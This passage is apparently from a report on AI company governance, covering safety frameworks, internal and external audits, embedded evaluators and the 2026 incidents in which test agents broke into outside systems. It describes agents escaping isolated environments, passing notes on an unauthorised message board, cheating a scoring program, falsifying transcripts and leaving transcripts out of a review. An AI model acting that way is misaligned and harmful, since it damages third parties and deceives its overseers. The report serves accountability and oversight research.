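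These are small studies of people who chose to talk, and a product manager would probably describe the same meetings differently. Still, they explain how a company's programme can be symbolic even when its staff are sincere. An ethics specialist who can offer only an argument is unlikely to prevail over a product manager whose bonus depends on a March launch.

### A model card that came late

AI developers have promised to publish safety information about their models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card, and published a short one on 16 April. Google said the release was experimental, though the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit in 2024, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

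Google may well have finished the testing before the launch, so the delay is poor evidence about the testing itself. The delay matters because Google called the release "experimental". If a company can postpone a duty by choosing a label for the release, compliance is effectively voluntary.

### OpenAI and the words "in conjunction with"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by not following its own safety framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the case could become the first test of the law.

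The dispute is about one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For "large-scale internal deployment" of any model with High cyber capability, the column of required safeguards lists protections against misalignment, meaning a model working against its developer's intentions. It sets no further condition. The neighbouring column describes the danger that such a model could escape OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction.

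OpenAI reads the phrase as a condition, which would mean that a model without long-range autonomy doesn't need the safeguards. The Midas Project reads the safeguards column literally, so that High cyber capability is enough to require them. An earlier outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also said that High cyber capability would trigger the safeguards, though it added "probably". In support of OpenAI's reading, another table in the framework links long-range autonomy to a special report on misalignment safeguards, which would be partly redundant if High cyber capability were enough by itself. The Midas Project's reading is still more natural, because a reader would look for the company's obligations in the column that lists them.

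OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release, conceded much of this. It called the wording ambiguous and promised to clarify it in a later version. It also disclosed that OpenAI had been monitoring its employees' use of such models for five months, but that this monitoring checked the model's actions only after it had taken them. OpenAI said that would not have been adequate for a formal report on the safeguards for internal deployment. So if the Midas Project is right about the wording, OpenAI probably didn't meet the requirement.

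Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The company told Nolan that substitute tests and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, supported that conclusion, but it had no robust test for the ability and no firm threshold. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks alone. According to the system card, American government testers saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new discoveries after tens of hours of work on difficult cyber tasks. This gives reason to doubt the company's conclusion, though it doesn't show that the model could run a whole attack unaided.

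OpenAI's framework had been public for almost ten months when the company announced its reading, and the alternative would have required safeguards it didn't have. The company may have honestly discovered that it wrote the rule badly, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the episode especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of a developer beyond following its own plan.

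In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, Johnston renewed the complaint. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quotes him asking where the safeguards were now that the company's models had worked alone for days. OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions but promised a technical report. The July incident involved different models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

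The allegation appears to remain unresolved. In February the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public case over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed. The office has since been monitoring the industry's compliance with state law more broadly, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

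On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state has yet to prove its claims in court.

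### The case for promises on paper

Defenders of written commitments can cite most of these episodes too. The FTC generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive act, but it can fine one for breaching an order, so Facebook's weak 2012 order made the $5 billion penalty possible. The Midas Project could make a specific accusation against OpenAI because the company had published a table. It would have had nothing to quote from a developer with no framework. Parliamentarians could count the days until Google's model card appeared because Google had promised to report on its models.

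A published policy can also help employees who want to object, because it is easier to tell a chief executive "This breaks our framework" than "I think this is unwise". Some commitments do seem to change decisions. In 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its test environments, and said it needed the time to meet its own standards for monitoring, alignment and security. The pause came after the July break-in, so public alarm may have mattered as much as the written standards.

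The argument depends on outsiders being able to understand the promise and on the company being unable to withdraw it easily, and both are in doubt. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development if a model can find previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston believed the July models had crossed that line but admitted the wording left room for dispute, since nobody outside the company knew how severe the flaws were. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

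### Telling a working programme from a symbolic one

Most companies report evidence of activity. A director, regulator or journalist can ask for the evidence of effect that corresponds to it.

| What the company reports | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| 98 per cent of staff completed the course | How many staff refused or reported a planted violation |
| The risk team reviewed every launch | Which launches the review delayed, changed or stopped |
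| The company has a responsible-AI team | When the team first saw the product, and whose targets suffer if it objects |
| Software approves low-risk projects | How often people disagree when they recheck a random sample |
| The outside assessor approved the programme | Which faults the assessor found before outsiders did |
| The company follows its safety framework | When it last changed or reinterpreted the framework, and which release was pending |

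Any of these answers can mislead. A review may never have stopped a launch because the company's engineers fix problems early, and a team that knows the board counts its interventions can demand trivial changes. The board should therefore read a few cases in full. If the risk team changed nine launches last year but eight of those changes only reworded a warning screen, the count of nine is no better evidence of effective oversight than the course completion rate.

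Outsiders can check the last row of the table most easily because published frameworks and release notes are dated. OpenAI excused a model by explaining what "in conjunction with" meant, and it published that explanation in the same document that announced the model.

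## What auditors can check, and when they can be believed

If the risk team picks which of its cases the board reads in full, the directors will see its best work. An internal auditor can pick a few at random, since she reports to the board and not to the risk team or the product team.

In a survey that Schuett cites, 86 per cent of 51 experts agreed that companies trying to build human-level AI should have an internal audit team. He thinks most of these companies could start with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then expand to between three and five auditors over two years.

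### Auditing models, systems and decisions

Gomez and colleagues sort the work into three levels. The table applies them to the computer-operating model.

| Level | A question for the auditors | What the answer leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the model really follow no more than 2 per cent of hidden instructions? | Whether staff would notice an attack that succeeded |
| System | Is the filter on for every customer, and does an alarm reach someone who can act? | How often attacks fool the model |
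| Governance | Did the person who approved the launch see all the test results? | Whether the safeguards work |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists and can delay a release. Their results also go out of date quickly because attackers keep finding new techniques. System-level audits use methods that computer security auditors already know, and their findings stay valid longer because a company changes its logging and access controls less often than its models.

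Governance-level audits are the cheapest, since they consist mostly of interviews and reading. They can also miss serious risks that a company has failed to address. Before hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, the company had risk registers and written incident procedures, but it had not fixed known flaws in its software.

A small audit team can't check everything. In a sample annual plan, Gomez and colleagues allot 100 days to checking a developer's tests for hacking ability, 100 to its misuse filters and 80 to its response to incidents. If an auditor has about 220 working days a year, those three audits would take nearly two thirds of a two-person team's time. Auditors therefore start where they think the most risk remains after controls.

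### Staff, timing and secrets

A developer can hire its own auditors, pay an outside firm to do all the work, or combine the two. In-house auditors learn how the company operates and can see secret material without taking it off the premises. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and a safety engineer who moves into audit might have to check controls she helped design.

An outside firm can start sooner than an in-house team and may look more independent, though less so if it also sells the developer consulting or software. But it will know less about the technology, and the developer has to share secrets with it. Gomez and colleagues prefer a mixture, in which an internal head of audit sets the plan and brings in specialists for particular jobs. A developer can also change the arrangement later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought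 most of it in-house by 2024.

Companies usually audit their high-risk areas once a year. That may be often enough to check who has the authority to approve a release, but the danger from a model can change enough within months to make an audit plan obsolete. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work.

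More frequent audits take engineers away from other safety work, so Gomez and colleagues would reserve them for the fastest-changing risks and for the months after a serious incident. A short, unscheduled review can take six to eight weeks. Software can check some controls continuously, such as whether a filter is on, but that software also needs auditing.

Deciding what auditors may see is the hardest of these choices. Professional standards call for auditors to see whatever they need, but a stolen copy of a dangerous model's weights could do enormous harm. Many audits don't require the weights. An auditor needs meeting minutes and interviews to find out who approved a launch, and server logs to find out whether the filter was on. When she needs highly secret material, the company can let her examine it for a limited time on a monitored computer that she can't copy from. OpenAI gave the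 evaluation group Apollo Research this kind of restricted access to the written reasoning of two models, o3 and o4-mini.

If the company refuses access, the auditor has to draw a weaker conclusion. Auditors distinguish "reasonable assurance", which requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, from "limited assurance", which they can give with less evidence. An auditor who has read only the policy on hidden instructions can report that the policy is sensible, but not that anyone follows it.

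### One audit from start to finish

In this invented example, the developer's rules require a second engineer to review every change to the live model or the software around it before the change reaches customers. The head of audit gives two auditors three weeks to find out whether this happens.

The auditors first need a list of changes. They take it from the servers, which log every change automatically, because the review team's records would omit any change that skipped review. The list has 4,000 entries for the first half of the year.

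Suppose that 5 per cent of the changes skipped review. If the auditors examine 20 changes at random, the probability that they find nothing wrong is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36.

The auditors would have more than a one-in-three chance of giving the board a clean result while 200 unreviewed changes were live. With a sample of 60, that probability falls to about 5 per cent (0.95⁶⁰). A clean sample of 60 is therefore fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but poor evidence that it is below 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, a sample of 60 would still contain no failures about 55 per cent of the time (0.99⁶⁰), and the auditors would need a sample of about 300 to reduce that probability to 5 per cent.

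This arithmetic doesn't work if the product team chooses the sample, and it covers only whether reviews took place. To judge the quality of the reviews, the auditors repeat a few of them and compare the results.

The auditors find three unreviewed changes in their 60 files. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent, a range too wide to be much use to the board. But all three were emergency changes, which the rules allow to go live immediately if someone reviews them within two days. The auditors write a short program to search the full list and find 310 emergency changes, 190 of which were never reviewed.

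As Schuett suggests, the auditors could also ask an engineer to violate a policy to see whether anyone catches it. Here, the engineer could label a harmless routine change as an emergency.

The finding might look like this, in a format adapted from the sample that Gomez and colleagues provide.

| Part of the finding | Entry |
|---|---|
| Risk rating | High |
| Finding | Nobody reviewed 190 of the 310 emergency changes made between January and June |
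| Impact | A faulty change could weaken a safeguard without anyone knowing |
| Recommendation | Reverse any emergency change automatically if it has no review after two days |
| Management's response | Agreed. Engineers will also review the 190 old changes by 31 August |
| Owner and due date | Head of platform engineering, 30 September |

The head of audit sends the report to the board's audit committee and informs senior managers, including the chief risk officer. If the managers had refused to fix the problem and she had thought the danger unacceptable, she would have discussed it with them first. If that failed, she would have had to take it to the board.

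In December the auditors check the repair. They examine every emergency change since the start of October. They also make one themselves on a test copy of the system, leave it unreviewed, and see whether the software reverses it after two days. If it doesn't, the finding stays open and they tell the audit committee that the deadline has passed. They don't accept an email from the head of platform engineering or a new paragraph in the policy as proof of the repair.

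### Objections to internal audit

Schuett accepts that auditors would annoy people and might delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks an audit team would probably have found flaws in some of its risk assessments, which could have delayed the release by further weeks or months. He argues that a rushed release can be expensive too. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value when Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in 2023. This argument applies only to mistakes that hurt the company, so the board must also be willing to accept delays that protect only outsiders.

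Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. A developer could train experienced auditors in AI, but they may be used to worrying about lawsuits rather than catastrophes. It could also train AI governance specialists to audit, but they may take too long to learn. Schuett recommends doing both and admits that he has no solution for finding a head of audit with all the right qualities. The example above suggests that the shortage matters less for some audits than for others, since any competent auditor could have found the 190 missing reviews, but it would take a specialist to judge the quality of the other 120.

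Internal audit might also give people a false sense of security. Schuett doubts this because he thinks nobody at these companies would treat it as a complete solution. He may be too optimistic about directors, who see a short report several times a year. A board that reads "no exceptions found" may not ask whether the auditors checked 20 changes or 300. The audit committee could require every report to state the sample size and the failure rate that a sample of that size could have missed. The committee also needs to know how far it can trust the auditors, so Schuett recommends that outsiders review their work every two or three years.

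The best evidence that good internal audit prevents wrongdoing comes from Matthew Ege's *Does Internal Audit Function Quality Deter Management Misconduct?* (2015). Ege used confidential data to score the quality of companies' internal audit departments. Companies with better departments were less likely to have a known case of management misconduct, such as false accounting, even after he allowed for the quality of the board, its audit committee and the outside auditor.

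Ege's result is an association, and part of it may arise because honest managers are more willing to pay for good auditors. But the true benefit of good auditors could also be larger than the measured one, because they probably expose more of the misconduct that occurs, which would make their companies look worse. The study concerns dishonest managers, and its result may not extend to honest engineers who misjudge a model.

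### How much an outside audit can establish

Even excellent internal auditors work for the developer, and the public rarely sees their reports. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside auditors examine confidential evidence and publish conclusions that others can rely on. These audits would cover the whole company, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. An auditor who tested only the computer-operating model would have missed the three customers whose filter was off.

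They define four AI Assurance Levels, so that readers can tell how much confidence an audit deserves.

- **Level 1** is the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can mostly judge a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more confidential information. They rely less on the company's statements and examine risks across the whole company.
- **Level 3** requires auditors to take still less on trust. It is not yet feasible, for both technical and organisational reasons.
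- **Level 4** would let auditors rule out any serious deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At both levels, a developer determined to deceive its auditors might succeed, for example by giving them a safer version of the model than the one its own engineers use. A favourable report today is therefore good evidence against carelessness but weaker evidence against fraud.

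An auditor's conclusion can expire quickly. Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. If an auditor approved a computer-operating model with its filter on, her approval would no longer cover any customer for whom the company switched the filter off.

Many of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that assess AI companies or might do so, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know the practical difficulties better than most, but their employers would gain work if audits became standard.

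### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test mainly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such tests miss harm during internal deployment and can't reveal weak procedures around the model. Models can also recognise that they are being tested, which makes their good behaviour harder to interpret.

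In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like that of employees, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Since then Anthropic has come closer to keeping the promise.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR may publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

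Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and it needs the company's approval to publish its review. An evaluator who needs such approval is more like a consultant than an auditor, because readers can't know what the company withheld.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they should hold no equity in the company. METR has also separated its embedded team from colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The comparison's main weakness is that Anthropic chose METR,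 whereas a bank can't choose its examiners.

There are also few auditors. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. But six auditors who choose their own questions could still find serious problems, just as a sample of 60 changes can expose a broken rule. It would be dangerous to assume that whatever they didn't examine is safe.

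OpenAI's first agreements, which it announced on 16 November, cover four evaluators with narrower tasks:

- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are investigating whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR had proposed a broader survey.
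- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is mainly about that question, and an internal auditor would normally ask it first. Mowshowitz thinks the four are good choices and their work is worth doing, but that their access falls far short of what Altman promised.

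The rules about talking to staff are the most restrictive. Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. An engineer who knew about the 190 missing reviews might not come forward if a manager would hear first.

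Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI can have confidential evidence redacted, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because they let readers see where evidence is missing, even if they can't see what it was.

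OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. The company may well intend to expand access after the pilot, but its promise in September did not include those limits. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed regard the new terms as a retreat.

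### An experiment on who pays the auditor

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that tested what happens when a company can no longer choose its auditor.

Gujarat required many industrial plants to have an outside auditor measure their pollution every year and report to the state regulator. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high readings could expect the plant to hire someone else the following year.

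The researchers worked with the regulator for two years and divided 473 plants at random into two groups of similar size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they made four changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers returned to some of the plants and repeated the measurements, so that they could catch false readings.
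- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust). The repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they were deliberate rather than careless.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. Auditors who worked under both systems at once also reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives and not from better auditors.

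The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. This modest average effect came mostly from the worst polluters, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. Honest reports gave these plants a reason to clean up because a regulator with power over them was reading the reports.

Because the researchers assigned plants at random, their experiment is much stronger evidence than the association Ege found or the history of any single scandal. But they made several changes together, so we can't tell how much each contributed. For example, changing who paid the auditors might have achieved little without the repeat measurements.

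### The auditors in the White House accord

Under the White House accord, the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. They choose and pay the auditors themselves, as Gujarat's plants did under the old system, and the accord sets no standards for independence. An auditor could therefore help design a developer's controls and then certify them, or agree to a scope that excludes the most serious risks, as Desai (2026) warns in *Schellman CEO*.

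Desai wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships, use defined criteria and submit to independent quality review. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, as her article discloses. A second critic, Patrick Sullivan, also works for an audit firm, A-LIGN. According to the summary of his article, *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), one benefit of a credible market is that it would protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. Both firms could gain from rules that kept such competitors out, so the two critics' proposals need close examination, but the Gujarat results support their basic concern.

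Even with disclosure and accreditation, the developer would still choose and pay its auditor. The accord's signatories could go further and copy the experiment by paying into a common fund, agreeing on a list of qualified auditors, and letting an outside body assign one to each company at random for a fixed fee. A second team could then repeat some of the tests on a stored copy of the same model. In the example of the 4,000 changes, that team would draw its own sample of 60 and check whether it found the same problem.

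Random assignment would be hard because few organisations can do this work. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the draw might include only a handful of names. Developers would also worry about sharing secrets with an auditor who had just come from a rival. METR may have more to lose from a dishonest report than an obscure pollution auditor in Gujarat did, because its reputation is the main reason anyone reads its findings. That gives it some protection against pressure from clients, but an accounting or security firm unknown to the public would have less.

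Somebody would also have to draw up the list, and if the government did it, politics might influence the choice. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted some of the best-qualified evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI development. Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit body to oversee auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

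Even with better auditors, the accord would give nobody the power to punish violations. In Gujarat, a regulator could punish the plants that honest auditors exposed.

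## The unauthorised-access incidents of 2026

AI agents from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organisations' computers before the two companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. These break-ins are the hardest test so far of the companies' risk, compliance and audit staff because they happened during training and testing, when nobody was seeking permission to launch a product and there was no launch review to stop them. The harm fell on organisations that had no part in the tests.

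### Three warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into parts of the systems behind Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it applies to customers' models to measure what the agents could do, and it relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

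Staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet when it should not have, and use an unauthorised message board where agents left notes for one another.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
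- On 5 July, a second alert followed the crash of an internal service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it, and they took it offline.

OpenAI made repairs over two days, told the service's supplier about the flaw, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet.

The people who answered the June alert knew about the message board. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response apparently did not grasp that it existed or why it mattered. NASA's senior managers were in much the same position with the Challenger's seals, which people below them had discussed for years.

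By 5 July, the agents had taken over a service meant to supply them with software, but an alert from a hacking test is easy to dismiss because the agents are supposed to be attacking something. The repairs closed the routes the agents had used but left in place some tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, which was one reason the agents kept looking for new routes.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and investigators found Hugging Face passwords and keys in files the agents had saved. According to OpenAI's report, Hugging Face confirmed when contacted that it had already cancelled two of them. OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents nine days after it began and about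 eight weeks after the first warning.

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day, 20 July, and the public on 21 July. It now concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Such an alert would have helped only if the team had then stopped the test, which staff had declined to do after the alert in June.

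### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep these agents apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could cheat it.

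The agents had also falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators assessed. Auditors usually treat a computer's log as better evidence than an employee's account, as in the earlier example of the 4,000 changes. If an agent can alter the log of its own actions, auditors need a second record that the agent can't access.

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company set the dates they could cover and excluded the earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned repairs from their review. Because of these limits, their report does not assess how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings, but it is strong evidence about what the agents did.

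OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators disclosed that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. Pollution auditors in Gujarat faced similar but cruder pressure.

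### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, an OpenAI agent doing an ordinary research task entered an Australian government system. It was looking for public data on spending per person on skin medicines in Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government*. When it could not get the data through the normal route, it found a way into non-public files on the Medicare statistics portal. It did not reach individual patients' records.

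OpenAI had logged the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on papers tabled on 23 November. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days later.

OpenAI took 55 days to log the break-in and another 29 to tell the agency. The first delay was a monitoring failure. The second was a decision, or a failure to make one, about when to notify a victim, which is ordinary work for a compliance function. The EU Code's five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach would have fallen on 17 August, though it didn't apply in Australia and this breach might not have counted as serious.

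The email began by notifying the agency of "a security vulnerability identified during our review of OpenAI model activity". An independent researcher reporting a flaw might have used similar wording, and a busy official could have treated the email as routine. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, criticised OpenAI's response.

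Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had waited to understand more of the facts, and had learned that it was better to inform people "even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

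Kwon's explanation is believable, since a premature warning can be wrong. But OpenAI told Hugging Face about its suspicions within a day, when it had far fewer facts than it did about Medicare by late August. Hugging Face already knew that somebody had attacked it and had said so publicly, while Services Australia apparently knew nothing. A developer is under the least pressure to report quickly when the victim hasn't noticed, so a rule with a fixed deadline is most useful then. Australia's government is considering such a rule, and OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome one.

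By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian government websites. It had also notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things their users had not intended.

### Anthropic's tests at a contractor

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the check on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day, and by 24 July had found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. On 27 July it tried to notify the three organisations whose systems its models had entered, but had not yet reached one of them. It published its findings on 30 July.

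All three incidents happened in or around test environments belonging to Irregular, a contractor that builds and helps run such tests. Irregular was also the contractor in cases at Meta and Google, so one supplier's mistakes can affect several developers. Anthropic had told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular and said neither company had known about the connection.

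The models then attacked real targets while trying to complete a fictional exercise. In one case they obtained several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems. A third model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Schuett's worry that two teams may each assume the other is handling a risk applies here to two companies. Anthropic accepted that carefully checking internet access before the tests, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped to expose the problem sooner. An auditor with no knowledge of AI could have checked internet access by trying to open a public web page from inside the supposedly sealed environment.

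The first search missed an incident from January 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in September. According to Anthropic, an AI agent had chosen which transcripts to review and had left out a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August, before METR had examined anything, because they had to assemble complete records for its investigation. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

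Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had disregarded or misread strong evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

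The July explanation was more comfortable for a company that sells those models, because a contractor can fix a network setting more easily than a developer can fix a model's judgement. Anthropic corrected the explanation within about two months, but a second-line reviewer might have objected before it was published.

The first three break-ins had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught them. Anthropic had described its search as proactive. Both points are fair, because Anthropic searched before any victim complained, but only after a competitor had announced a similar failure.

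The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported a further case on 4 August. It had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test, and the model took unauthorised actions online. The Institute needed limits on what the model could do once connected, because a check for accidental internet access would not have helped.

### Who owned the control and who found the problem

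In the table, "unclear" marks points that the published accounts leave open.

| Question | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's contractor tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which control failed? | Isolation of the test environment; the response to earlier alerts | Unclear | Internet access left open; too little live monitoring |
| Who owned it? | OpenAI; responsible post unclear | OpenAI; responsible post unclear | Shared by Anthropic and Irregular; responsible posts unclear |
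| Who should have checked it? | Incident responders examined the alerts; who approved the restart on 7 July is unclear | Unclear | Both companies; no named checker |
| Who discovered the problem? | Hugging Face found the break-in; OpenAI traced it to its agents | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic, in searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure |
| How long did that take? | 9 days from the start of the attack | 55 days | Up to about 3 months for the first three cases; about 7 for the fourth |
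| Whom did the company tell? | Hugging Face the same day, the public a day later | Services Australia, 29 days after logging it | Irregular and the affected organisations from 3 days later, the public after 6; timing for the fourth victim unclear |

The companies may have good reasons not to name individuals. Anthropic says it follows a "blameless" approach, in which staff examine a failure without punishing anyone, so that people will admit mistakes. But a company can say which role was responsible without blaming the person who held it. If the rules had made one manager responsible for confirming that each test environment was sealed, outsiders could at least ask whether that manager had the time and tools to do it.

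Neither of Anthropic's posts from July and August mentions the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the technical report, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and repairs. It is unclear whether anyone told them about the alerts in June and early July.

### Pauses and new rules

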